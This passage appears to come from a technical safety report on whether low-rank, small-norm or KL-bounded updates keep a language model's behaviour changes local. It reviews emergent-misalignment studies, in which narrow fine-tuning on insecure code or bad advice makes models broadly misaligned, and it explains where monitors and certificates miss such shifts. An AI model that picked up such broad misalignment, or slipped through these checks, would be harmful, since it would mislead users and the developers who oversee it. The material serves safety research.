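The vector v determines how much the output changes for each input, and u determines the direction of the change. The output stays the same only if the input activation a is orthogonal to v, and activations from real text are hardly ever exactly orthogonal to a given direction. A rank-1 update therefore moves the output along only one direction, but it does so for almost every input.

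If v points along a component that nearly all activations share, the update adds roughly the same vector to the layer's output whatever the user asks, like the constant shift along a persona direction in the previous section. If v instead points along a component found only in activations on tax questions, the output barely changes on other questions. With the same s, both updates have the same rank, number of parameters and norm.

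A weight change with a small norm can also have a large effect on some inputs. Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose entries are random numbers with a typical size of 0.01. Its Frobenius norm is then about 41, and it turns an activation of length 1 into an output of length about 0.64. A rank-1 change with s = 1 has a norm of 1, or 2.4% of the norm of W. A random activation of length 1 has a component of about 1/64 along v, so the change adds a vector of length about 1/64 to the output, which is also 2.4% of the output's length. But for an activation of length 1 that points along v, the change adds a vector of length 1, about one and a half times as long as the original output. A full-rank change with the same norm could spread evenly over all directions and change the output by 2.4% for every activation. Among changes with the same Frobenius norm, a rank-1 change has the largest possible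 effect on its worst-case input.

A low rank can help a developer decide which tests to rerun first. If an update consists of one rank-1 change, the developer can compute v·a for every stored test prompt and start with the prompts that the update affects most at that layer. This is less direct when an update changes many layers, because each changed layer alters the activations that reach the next. The method also can't reveal effects on prompts outside the stored set.

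### How far a gradient step reaches

The developer does not choose u and v, which result from training. To see which inputs an update will affect, consider one step of gradient descent on a training example x. The gradient g(x) lists how fast the loss, the measure of error on that example, rises with each trained weight. The step moves the weights by −η g(x), where η is the learning rate. The loss on another input x′ then changes by approximately

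$$-\eta\; g(x)\cdot g(x').$$

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) derived this relation in *Stiffness*, with an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. They tested it on image classifiers and on BERT, an early language model. They call two examples "stiff" if a step on one also lowers the loss on the other, and "anti-stiff" if it raises that loss. If the two gradients are orthogonal, the step has no first-order effect on x′.

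For a language model, a developer cares about the probabilities of replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the corresponding formula, which comes from an analysis by Ren and Sutherland:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y).$$

Here π(y | x′) is the probability of output y on input x′, and G(x, y) is the error signal on the training example. K(x′, x), the empirical neural tangent kernel, contains the inner products between the gradients of the model's output scores on the two inputs. A(x′) converts a change in scores into a change in log-probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula only to the first token of a reply, because earlier work found that this token largely determines whether a model refuses. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) applies the same analysis to reinforcement learning.

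The number of trained parameters enters K only as the number of terms in a sum. Many terms can cancel, and a few can add up to a large total. A single layer makes this easier to see. If a is the activation that reaches the layer and δ is the rate at which the loss rises with the layer's output, the gradient for the layer's matrix is δaᵀ. The overlap between two inputs at that layer is therefore

$$(a\cdot a')\,(\delta\cdot\delta').$$

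Even in full fine-tuning, a gradient step on a single token is a rank-1 change with v along the activation a. How far its effects reach depends on whether other inputs produce similar activations and whether the loss pulls the output in a similar direction. The extreme case is training only a layer's bias, a list of 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to its output whatever the input. The bias has half as many parameters as the rank-1 change, but training it alters the layer's output by the same amount on every prompt.

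Some evidence suggests that this kind of overlap matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code. They recorded activations on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts before and after the update. Using the 128 main directions in which activations on the training prompts shifted, they could reconstruct the shifts on the unrelated prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. Prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before the update shifted in more similar ways. At layer 32 of 64, this prior overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. They ran this analysis on three combinations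 of model and data, all from one model family.

The gradient-overlap account also gives developers some reason to expect local effects. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) calls a classifier locally elastic if a step on one input mainly changes its predictions on similar inputs. The paper shows a nonlinear classifier with this property, which linear classifiers lack. In a network trained on images from 100 classes, Fort and colleagues found that a step on one image helped other images of the same class most, and helped related classes more than unrelated ones. The distance over which a step had an effect was shorter at higher learning rates, and once the network began to overfit, a step stopped helping even other images of the same class. How local a step is therefore depends partly on training settings that are not reflected in the update's rank or parameter count.

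But "similar" here means similar in the model's own computation. Insecure code and marriage advice are different topics, but if the model uses the same feature to represent ill intent towards the user in both, their gradients overlap. A reviewer who sorts prompts by subject would miss this overlap.

A developer could try to measure the overlaps before training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction, so its initial value is a reasonable proxy for later values. The paper notes that the exact kernel is infeasible to compute for a large language model.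 An approximation might rank stored prompts by risk, which would help in choosing tests, but it would not bound the total effect of thousands of steps or cover a cue that nobody had listed.

### Emergent misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

Low rank alone does not show that an update's effects are local, because even a rank-1 update, the lowest rank possible, can cause a broad shift. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

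In some of the financial-advice runs described earlier, Rao and colleagues also used a rank-1 adapter with a scaling factor of 256, compared with 64 for a rank-32 adapter. LoRA normally multiplies the product BA by this factor divided by the rank, which would give a multiplier of 256 at rank 1 and 2 at rank 32. A developer who reports only the rank omits the scaling factor, which can make the weight change from the same matrices a hundred times larger.

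Low rank might still make broad shifts rarer or milder, and a developer could use that in a weaker argument for locality. Whether low rank has this effect seems to depend on the model and the data.

### Rank and full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B

In the most direct comparison, low-rank training produced more misalignment than full fine-tuning, which updates every weight (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026, *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*). Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from Betley and colleagues, using either rank-32 LoRA or full fine-tuning, with the same data, prompt format and starting weights. They then asked the eight open questions and collected 800 answers per model, or 2,000 in some runs. Another Qwen model judged the answers, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of a sample of 678. Unlike Betley and colleagues, Drake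 and Eberstadt counted incoherent answers in the denominator, which makes their rates slightly lower.

The instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. For the base model, which had no post-training, the rates were 1.8% and 0.06%. Training on secure code gave rates near zero with either method. The contrast held across four training runs per condition. Changing the learning rate and the number of passes through the data did not produce misalignment in the fully fine-tuned model.

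Within LoRA, the misalignment rate fell as the rank rose:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Each row comes from a single training run, and the rate at rank 32 is higher than the 3.4% in the main comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain. Models trained at higher ranks answered more of the questions with code, which could have hidden misalignment, but the rate also fell in the column for coherent prose. These models also wrote somewhat more insecure code, so they were learning the narrow behavior.

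Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little freedom to build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so training can reduce the loss more easily by strengthening a misaligned persona. They suggest that a fully fine-tuned model has enough freedom to learn the narrow skill separately. In their experiments, pushing the original model's activations towards the misaligned persona lowered its loss on insecure code, but the same push made almost no difference in the fully fine-tuned model. If this explanation is right, restricting an update to low rank to keep its effects local can instead make them spread.

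### The norm penalty, smaller models and medical advice

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the size of the update explains the result by repeating full fine-tuning with a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the original weights, which keeps the update small. If full fine-tuning had avoided misalignment only because it could make large changes, a strong penalty should have brought the misalignment back.

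| Penalty strength | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | not given here |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | not given here |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0% |

As the penalty grew, the model stopped learning to write insecure code and its answers became more coherent, so the penalty was clearly restricting training. Misalignment stayed near zero throughout, at 1 to 9 answers out of 800. The size of the update therefore does not explain why full fine-tuning avoided misalignment. The test can't show whether a small norm would prevent misalignment, because the unpenalised run produced almost none. Drake and Eberstadt also ran it only once per setting and only on insecure code.

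The rank effect disappeared on smaller models. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. A developer who tested an update on a small model to save money would have seen nothing unusual. In Gemma-2-27B, the training doubled the share of insecure code, but misalignment was only 1.7%, against 0.5% in the comparison.

Full fine-tuning did not prevent broad shifts in general. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, about 22% of the instruction-tuned model's answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 24%. Training on risky financial advice gave 13.9%, and training on extreme-sports advice gave 6.4%. They then kept only the largest components of the medical update. Misalignment rose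 steadily with the number of components they kept, so the harmful effect was spread over many directions.

They attribute the difference to how close the training data is to broadly misaligned behaviour. Bad medical advice is close, so training on it causes misalignment under any method. Insecure code is further away in this model, so training on it causes broad misalignment only when the method has little capacity. They acknowledge that their direct measure of this distance is weak, and that they predicted the result of LoRA on medical data but did not test it. The explanation also has to allow for differences between models, because other researchers misaligned GPT-4o by fully fine-tuning it on insecure code.

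Almost all of these results come from one model family. Still, on insecure code, the method that a developer would have defended as more conservative produced the higher rate.

### The opposite trend in other models

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* that misalignment rose with rank. They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sycophantic answers, insecure code and bad medical advice, with one run for each combination of model, dataset and rank.

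| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 10% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 19% | 25% |

Full fine-tuning on two other datasets, misinformation and risky financial advice, gave 17% to 37% misaligned answers in all 24 runs.

These results don't necessarily contradict Drake and Eberstadt's. Drake and Eberstadt saw the rate fall with rank in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, whereas the datasets here include openly harmful advice, whose effects also spread under full fine-tuning in the larger model. The two teams also adapted different layers and used different prompt formats. But a developer with a new model and a new dataset can't know in advance which trend will apply.

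Nghiem and colleagues also fitted a predictor of the misalignment rate from the Frobenius norm of the LoRA update. They counted a training checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On datasets the predictor had not seen, it missed 109 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised a false alarm on 42 of 251 safe ones. A version that used a separate norm for each layer missed 37 and raised 27 false alarms. Knowing how large the change was in each layer therefore improved the predictions, but even this version missed about one dangerous checkpoint in six.

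### Retained skills and retained dispositions

The best defence of low-rank updates is that they tend to damage old abilities less than full fine-tuning does. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that low-rank LoRA improved models less than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics but preserved more of their performance on other tasks.

Newer work supports the argument for low-rank updates in some settings. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on a sequence of language tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But LoRA also learned less, with a final average accuracy of 59.5% against 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

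LoRA may forget less only because it learns less. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B after both had learned about the same amount. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, both learned 168 new items, while full fine-tuning forgot 188 old ones and LoRA forgot 176. On medical questions, LoRA forgot slightly more, 286 against 264. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) cites a study that found LoRA's advantage to be common but not universal.

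Even where the advantage is real, it concerns a model's skills (what it can do), while safety tests often concern its dispositions (what it tends to do). In the notation used earlier, a forgetting benchmark measures r(b, M, Q) where b is "answers correctly". That rate can stay the same while the rate of "encourages the user to do something dangerous" rises, because the two tests use different prompts and measure different behaviors. For example, a model may still answer every chemistry question correctly but have become more willing to help with dangerous requests.

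The persona account suggests that keeping the old features intact can even work against the developer, because the malicious character also stays available and the update only has to strengthen it. This is consistent with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that the lowest rank gave the most misalignment on insecure code.

In a safety case, evidence about forgetting can support the claim that an update has not damaged an ability that a safeguard relies on, such as recognising a harmful request. It does not support the claim that the model will act on that recognition as often as before.

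### Edits that change single facts

Knowledge editing is the field that has tried hardest to make small weight changes local. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, which changes one fact by making a rank-1 change to one matrix in the middle of the network. Their best-known example moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Let k∗ be the activation that represents the subject, here the tower. ROME computes

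$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T},$$

where Λ is a vector chosen so that k∗ now produces the new fact, and C is a matrix that records which activation directions are common in ordinary text. For any other activation k, the output changes by Λ multiplied by k∗ᵀC⁻¹k. The factor C⁻¹ reduces the weight of common directions, so ordinary text should be affected little. Any locality that ROME achieves therefore comes from its deliberate choice of direction, since a rank-1 change with a different v could affect nearly every input. MEMIT, a later method by Meng and colleagues, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

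The ROME paper measures locality with neighbourhood prompts, which ask about similar subjects that the edit should not affect. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model should still place other Paris landmarks in Paris. The KL and agreement measures described in the first section extend the check to unrelated samples. These are useful tests of factual side effects, but they don't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests or answers honestly.

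Changing one fact logically requires changes to others. If a model learns that someone is Johnny Depp's son, it should also conclude that he is the brother of Depp's daughter. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested the leading editing methods on a benchmark of about 5,000 edits and found that they failed to make such changes consistently. An edit can thus be too local in its meaning if the developer defines D too narrowly.

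Some edits also damaged the whole model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues showed that a single edit could make a model collapse, with large drops in performance on unrelated tasks. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli applied ROME and MEMIT edits one after another. The models gradually lost earlier edits and general abilities, then deteriorated abruptly.

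In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Gupta and colleagues later traced ROME's sudden collapses to irregularities in its implementation. Their corrected version no longer collapsed during long sequences of edits. Both versions make rank-1 changes to a single matrix, so a developer could not have told them apart by the rank of the change and the number of changed weights alone.

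## Proving that a region of weights is safe

A developer can try to calculate how small a weight change must be to be safe, which the update's rank and norm don't show. The developer picks a property the model must keep, proves that the property holds for every weight setting in some region around the current one, and keeps the update inside that region.

Suppose a model with two weights, f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂, must stay above 0 at the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1), where it equals 1 and 3. If an update changes each weight by at most r, the output changes by at most r(|x₁| + |x₂|), so it stays at or above 1 − 2r at the first input and 3 − 3r at the second. Both bounds are positive when r is below 0.5, so any update within that limit is safe in this sense, whatever data it was trained on.

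Now suppose an update moves the weights from (2, −1) to (1.6, −1.4), lowering each by 0.4. The outputs at the two named inputs are 0.2 and 1.8, which satisfy the proof's guarantee. But at (0.6, 1), the output falls from 0.2 to −0.44. The proof is still correct because it didn't cover that input. If the developer had named it too, r would have had to stay below 0.125.

### δ-safe updates and locally invariant domains

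Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, extend this reasoning to neural networks. Let θ be the vector of all the model's weights, and let φ(θ, x, y) score how badly the model does on input x with correct answer y, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. An update mechanism M takes the weights and a new training set S and returns a change to the weights. M is δ-safe for a distribution P of inputs and answers if

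$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta + M(\theta, S),\,x,\,y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every training set } S.$$

The definition covers every training set, including one that an attacker has poisoned. It doesn't require the update to teach the model anything, so a mechanism that never changes the weights is δ-safe as long as the current model meets the limit.

A locally invariant domain is a connected set T of weight settings that contains θ and in which every setting meets the limit. Any mechanism that always produces weights inside T is δ-safe. In the two-weight example, T is a square around (2, −1).

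If φ is 1 when the model shows behaviour b and 0 otherwise, the average is the rate r(b, M₁, Q) from the first section, with P supplying the inputs Q. The guarantee therefore holds for every update inside T, but only on average over inputs, so an update could still make the model show b on a rare trigger. The guarantee also limits only how far the rate can rise. To rule out a fall, such as a drop in urgent-care recommendations, the developer needs a second proof that the rate stays above a floor.

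The guarantee also covers a series of updates. If every update stays inside the same T, the last model meets the same limit as the first, so small permitted changes cannot add up to exceed it.

### Interval bounds on the weights

To prove something about every setting in T, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take T to be a box, in which each weight has a lower and an upper limit. They then use interval bound propagation, which computes a range for every number inside the network. Suppose a layer's weights lie within R of W, entry by entry, and the activations that reach it lie within s of z. The layer's output then lies within

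$$|W|\,s + R\,|z| + R\,s$$

of Wz, where the bars mean that each entry is replaced by its absolute value. In the two-weight example the inputs are fixed, so s is zero and only the middle term remains. If the activation function is monotonic, like ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), the method applies it to both ends of the range and moves on to the next layer.

At the last layer, the method assumes that the correct class gets its lowest possible score and every other class gets its highest. If the correct class still has the highest score, the network classifies that input correctly for every weight setting in the box. The method takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once.

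The interval method can give ranges that are much too wide, because it treats each intermediate number as free to vary independently. Suppose a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 multiplies an input of 1, the next layer copies the result to two neurons, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but the method only shows that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The ranges become looser as the network gets deeper and wider. Since a range in an early layer widens through every later one, the method may allow almost no change to the early layers of a deep network.

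### Finding the largest region and staying in it

A larger box leaves more room for learning, so the method searches for the largest one that still meets the limit. It uses gradient steps to widen the box and a penalty that grows whenever the worst-case score exceeds δ. Accuracy jumps between values and has no useful gradient, so the search uses a smooth stand-in for it, but the final certificate uses accuracy itself.

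A box's size was a poor guide to its usefulness. The boxes kept growing throughout a 1,000-step search, but the ones that best allowed the model to learn its next task appeared early. The paper suggests that the search widened the limits on unimportant weights while tightly restricting weights the next task needed. The same problem arises in the two-weight example. A box that lets the first weight fall by 0.85 and the second by 0.1 also meets the requirement at both inputs, and an update that mainly needs to lower the first weight fits only in that box.

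The researchers therefore save several boxes and choose among them later. They also tried using a small sample of data from the next task to guide the search. On a handwritten-digit benchmark, average accuracy on the second task was 20% with an unguided box and 73% when they used the sample and froze 82.5% of the weights. Freezing weights without the sample raised accuracy to 39% at best. Results varied a lot between runs. The certificate holds for any training data, but finding a box that leaves room for useful learning may depend on knowing roughly what the next update is for.

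Once a box has been proven safe, training can use any method. After each step, a projection moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end. With a box of ±0.4 in the two-weight example, a proposed update to (1.2, −1) becomes (1.6, −1). The proposed update also met the requirement, with outputs of 0.2 and 1.4, so the projection undid part of a harmless change.

### The finite-sample correction

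The definition concerns the average over P, but a developer has only a finite sample of N inputs. If φ lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin needed for confidence 1 − β. The worst-case score measured on the sample must be at most

$$\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the measured worst-case error rate must be 6.1% or less to meet a 10% limit. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million samples. The developer only has to do this sampling once per region, but it is still a lot for a behaviour that should occur less than once in a thousand replies.

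The samples must be independent draws from P, and the developer must not have used them to fit the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for a held-out set, but the pseudocode in their appendix uses the same dataset for training and for the region search. A developer who follows the pseudocode would need fresh samples for the final certificate.

### What the experiments certified

The experiments cover two image benchmarks and two language tasks.

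| Experiment | Weights the later updates could change | Frozen part |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, five tasks of two digits each | The whole network: two small convolutional layers and one dense layer | None |
| CIFAR-10 images, five tasks of two classes each | The final classifier | ResNet-18 image model |
| Hate-speech detection, moved to five new datasets | One linear layer | Commercial or open embedding model |
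| Sentiment analysis, moved from English to other languages | One linear layer | Embedding model |

The MNIST network has fewer than 100,000 weights. In the language experiments, a fixed embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the certified layer classifies that list.

On the image benchmarks, the method was generally competitive with standard ways of preventing a network from forgetting earlier tasks, which give no guarantees. On some CIFAR-10 tasks, its certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the uncertified methods reached, as expected of a worst-case bound. In the hate-speech experiments, keeping updates inside the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new dataset. The paper gives its certified accuracies only in plots, and describes those in the language experiments as conservative but large enough to be useful.

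The method took 43 seconds to learn two MNIST tasks, compared with 16 seconds for plain training. InterContiNet, an earlier method that also certifies weight intervals, took 70 seconds. The region search took 13 of the 27 seconds that the method added to plain training, slightly less than half, although the paper attributes most of the added time to it.

### Repairs that provably leave other inputs alone

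The certificates above protect a property on average. In neural network repair, researchers start from a known error and try to prove that a fix works and, in some cases, that it changes nothing elsewhere.

These proofs often use the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) repairs whole regions by enforcing a linear requirement only at their corners, since a linear function that meets such a requirement at every corner also meets it everywhere in between. This guarantees that the requirement holds throughout the repaired region, but the update can still change the network's outputs elsewhere.

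*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) confines a repair's effects to a known area. The method leaves the original network as it is and adds a small patch network to its output. The patch combines a linear correction with a switch that equals 1 throughout the faulty region and drops quickly to 0 outside it. Fu and Li prove that, if the switch is steep enough, the output stays exactly the same on every linear region that doesn't touch the faulty one. The output on neighbouring regions may change slightly, but those that met the specification still do. This is a strong form of locality because it covers every input outside a known area.

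| Network | Size | Repair | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | About 3,000 parameters | 87 faulty regions | 97.9% to 97.8% |
| MNIST classifier | Two hidden layers of 256 neurons | 100 inputs | 98.0% to 99.0% |
| Modified AlexNet image classifier | About 60 million parameters | 50 inputs | 83.1% to 81.3% |

The AlexNet repair has a weaker guarantee. The calculation requires a lot of compute when inputs have many dimensions, so Fu and Li applied the patch to the activations at a late layer. The change is local in those activations but not necessarily in the images, because any image whose activations fall in the repaired region gets the correction, even if it looks very different from the images being repaired.

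The guarantees are narrower still for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repaired BERT and DistilBERT, two small language classifiers, by changing one 768 by 768 matrix just before the final layer. In each of four experiments, the repair had to correct 47 to 108 misclassified texts and preserve the model's predictions on 200 or 800 others, and it did both perfectly. But on held-out texts from the same dataset as the preserved ones, DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 91.4% on sentiment and from 99.2% to 83.8% on textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Without the constraints on preserved texts, general accuracy fell to near zero. The guarantee did not extend to similar texts outside the constraints, as with the input (0.6, 1) in the two-weight example.

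### Behaviours that nobody listed

A certified region makes the argument from a feature of the update more rigorous. Feature F becomes "the weights stay inside T", and the second premise becomes a theorem. But the theorem covers only the specified property on the specified distribution, and broad shifts appear in behaviours that nobody thought to specify. A region certified only for refusals could contain a model like the one trained on insecure code, which usually still refused harmful requests. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small networks written by language models, describes a similar limitation, since its method certifies a network built on an outdated tax schedule as readily as a correct one.

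A developer could list many more behaviours, but each one can shrink the region, as adding a single input did in the two-weight example. Some behaviours are also hard to express as φ. Interval bounds work well when φ is a classifier's accuracy, but deciding whether a reply encourages a user to do something dangerous requires judging a long text, and developers usually have another language model do this.

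Certifying the judge separately doesn't close this gap. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) offers such certificates, but each applies to one distribution of replies, which depends on the model that wrote them, its sampling settings and the prompts. An update produces a different model, so a certificate for the previous model's replies does not carry over, and a new one must be calculated on freshly labelled replies.

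An auditor may also need proof that an update stayed inside the region. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) presents cryptographic proofs that a weight change stays within a declared norm, rank or sparsity limit, without revealing the weights, and tests them on GPT-2. The paper states that this does not guarantee benign behaviour. A proof that an update's Frobenius norm is smaller than the shortest distance from the current weights to the edge of a certified box would also prove that the updated weights lie inside the box. But a limit that small would rule out most of the updates the box allows.

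### How far the proofs scale

Certificates for weight changes in real language models exist, but they cover a tiny share of the weights. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, studied the output head, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for each possible token. Everything before the head stays fixed, so the activations that reach it don't change. They add up the largest shift the permitted edits could cause in each score and check that it is smaller than the winning token's lead. This is essentially the calculation from the two-weight example.

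The certified region in OLMoE-1B-7B covers 27,550 output-head weights, about 0.0004% of the model's roughly seven billion. Any combination of these 27,550 weights can change sign. Tests on 8,192 fresh passages, with eight steps of continuation each, bounded the probability that any permitted combination changes a required prediction at 0.217% in one configuration and 0.260% in another. The certified region in SmolLM2-1.7B covers 21,874 weights, with bounds of 0.121% and 0.292%.

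The method is meant for compressing models and tolerating faults in stored weights, so it looks for edits that leave predictions unchanged, whereas a training update has to change some predictions. The method also doesn't extend easily to earlier layers. As Eamaz and Soltanalian point out, changing one layer of an ordinary network can change the inputs to every later layer, so separate proofs for each layer do not combine into a proof for the whole model.

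None of these methods certifies a region that spans all the layers of a language model, which a developer would need for ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They are better suited to a small classifier on top of a frozen model, such as a content filter whose required accuracy on a known kind of text can be stated exactly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point to a similar use in medicine, where US Food and Drug Administration guidance allows manufacturers to plan model updates if they can show beforehand that the updates are safe.

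## KL divergence to the previous model as a ground

A limit on the KL divergence between the updated and previous models covers every property of a reply, including those nobody thought to list, whereas a certified region protects only the properties the developer specified when computing it. If two models give nearly the same probability to every possible reply, they must refuse, flatter and deceive at nearly the same rates.

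Here feature F is a measured KL divergence from the previous model that falls below some bound, and the second premise of the argument becomes a theorem. The theorem allows more change in rare behaviours than one might expect from a small bound, and it applies only to the replies and inputs on which the developer measured the divergence.

### From a divergence to a limit on every behaviour

Take a single input, and let d be the KL divergence from the updated model to the previous one over whole replies. Let p be the probability that the updated model's reply shows behaviour b, and q the same probability for the previous model. Now sort all possible replies into two groups, those that show b and those that don't. Grouping replies can only hide differences between the models, so the divergence between the two groupings is at most d. *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy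 Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) derives this two-outcome bound for any event:

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; d.$$

Pinsker's inequality is a simpler and looser consequence. Hold p fixed and vary q. The left-hand side is zero when q = p, and its slope is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the slope is always at least 4|q − p| in size, so the left-hand side is at least 2(p − q)². This gives

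$$|p-q| \;\le\; \sqrt{d/2}.$$

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same reduction to two outcomes to prove refined versions of such bounds. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the two-outcome bound is always at least as tight as Pinsker's, but that solving it for the unknown probability requires a numerical search.

Both bounds also hold for rates over many inputs. If we count an input and its reply as one outcome and draw the inputs from the same distribution Q for both models, then d becomes the average divergence per reply, and p and q become the rates r(b, M₁, Q) and r(b, M₀, Q) in the locality claim.

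### What 0.02 nats per reply allows

With d = 0.02, Pinsker's bound is √0.01, so no behaviour's rate can move by more than 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The two-outcome bound depends on the previous rate:

| Rate in the previous model | Highest new rate, Pinsker | Highest new rate, two-outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 16.5% |
| 1% | 11% | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.0% | 0.63% |
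| 1 in a million | 10.0% | 0.29% |

This is a real limit for common behaviours, but it allows a large relative increase in rare ones. A failure that occurred once in a million replies from the previous model could become about 2,900 times as frequent. In a service with ten million conversations a day, 10 failures a day could become nearly 29,000.

The permitted rate falls slowly because it depends on the previous rate only through a logarithm. *Sharp phase transitions in high-dimensional changepoint detection* (2024) contains an inequality that shows this. If the new rate p is at most one half and at least 7.4 times the previous rate q, then p ln(p/q) is at most 2d. When the previous rate falls a thousandfold, from 0.1% to one in a million, the highest new rate in the table falls only about fourfold. To hold a one-in-a-million failure rate below two in a million, the developer would need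 to keep the divergence below about 0.0000004 nats per reply.

The bound also limits how far a behaviour's rate can fall, but an uncommon desirable behaviour can still disappear entirely. A KL divergence of −ln(1 − q) nats is enough to remove a behaviour with previous rate q, and this is below 0.02 for any rate up to about 2%. If the previous model advised urgent care in 1.5% of replies, an updated model could stop doing so altogether and stay within the limit.

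The table assumes that the divergence runs from the updated model to the previous one, so it averages over replies that the updated model writes. The opposite direction lets a developer reuse stored replies from the previous model, but new failures hardly ever appear among those replies, and the guarantee is weaker. If the old-to-new divergence is 0.02 nats, the probability of a failure can rise from one in a million to about 2%.

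### From tokens to whole replies

Developers often report the divergence per token, averaged over the length of the reply. The bounds need the total for the whole reply. The chain rule for KL divergence, which *Positive-rate PCA and IPS with stationary Bernoulli measures are rapidly forgetful* (2026) states in general form, connects the two. For a reply of T tokens,

$$d = \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t,$$

where d_t is the divergence between the models' predictions for token t, averaged over the earlier tokens that the updated model would write.

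At 0.02 nats per token, a reply of 500 tokens has a total divergence of 10 nats. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that Pinsker's inequality already rules nothing out at 2 nats, where it allows a probability to change by 1. The two-outcome bound is also weak at 10 nats. It allows any behaviour that the previous model showed more than once in about 22,000 replies to become certain, and a one-in-a-million failure to rise to about 76%. A total of 0.02 nats over 500 tokens would require an average of 0.00004 nats per token.

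Agents make this harder because the sum runs over every token the model writes in a session. Text returned by a web page or a program adds nothing to the sum, since the page or program responds to a given action in the same way whichever model is running. But an agent that writes 50,000 tokens reaches a total of 10 nats at an average of 0.0002 nats per token.

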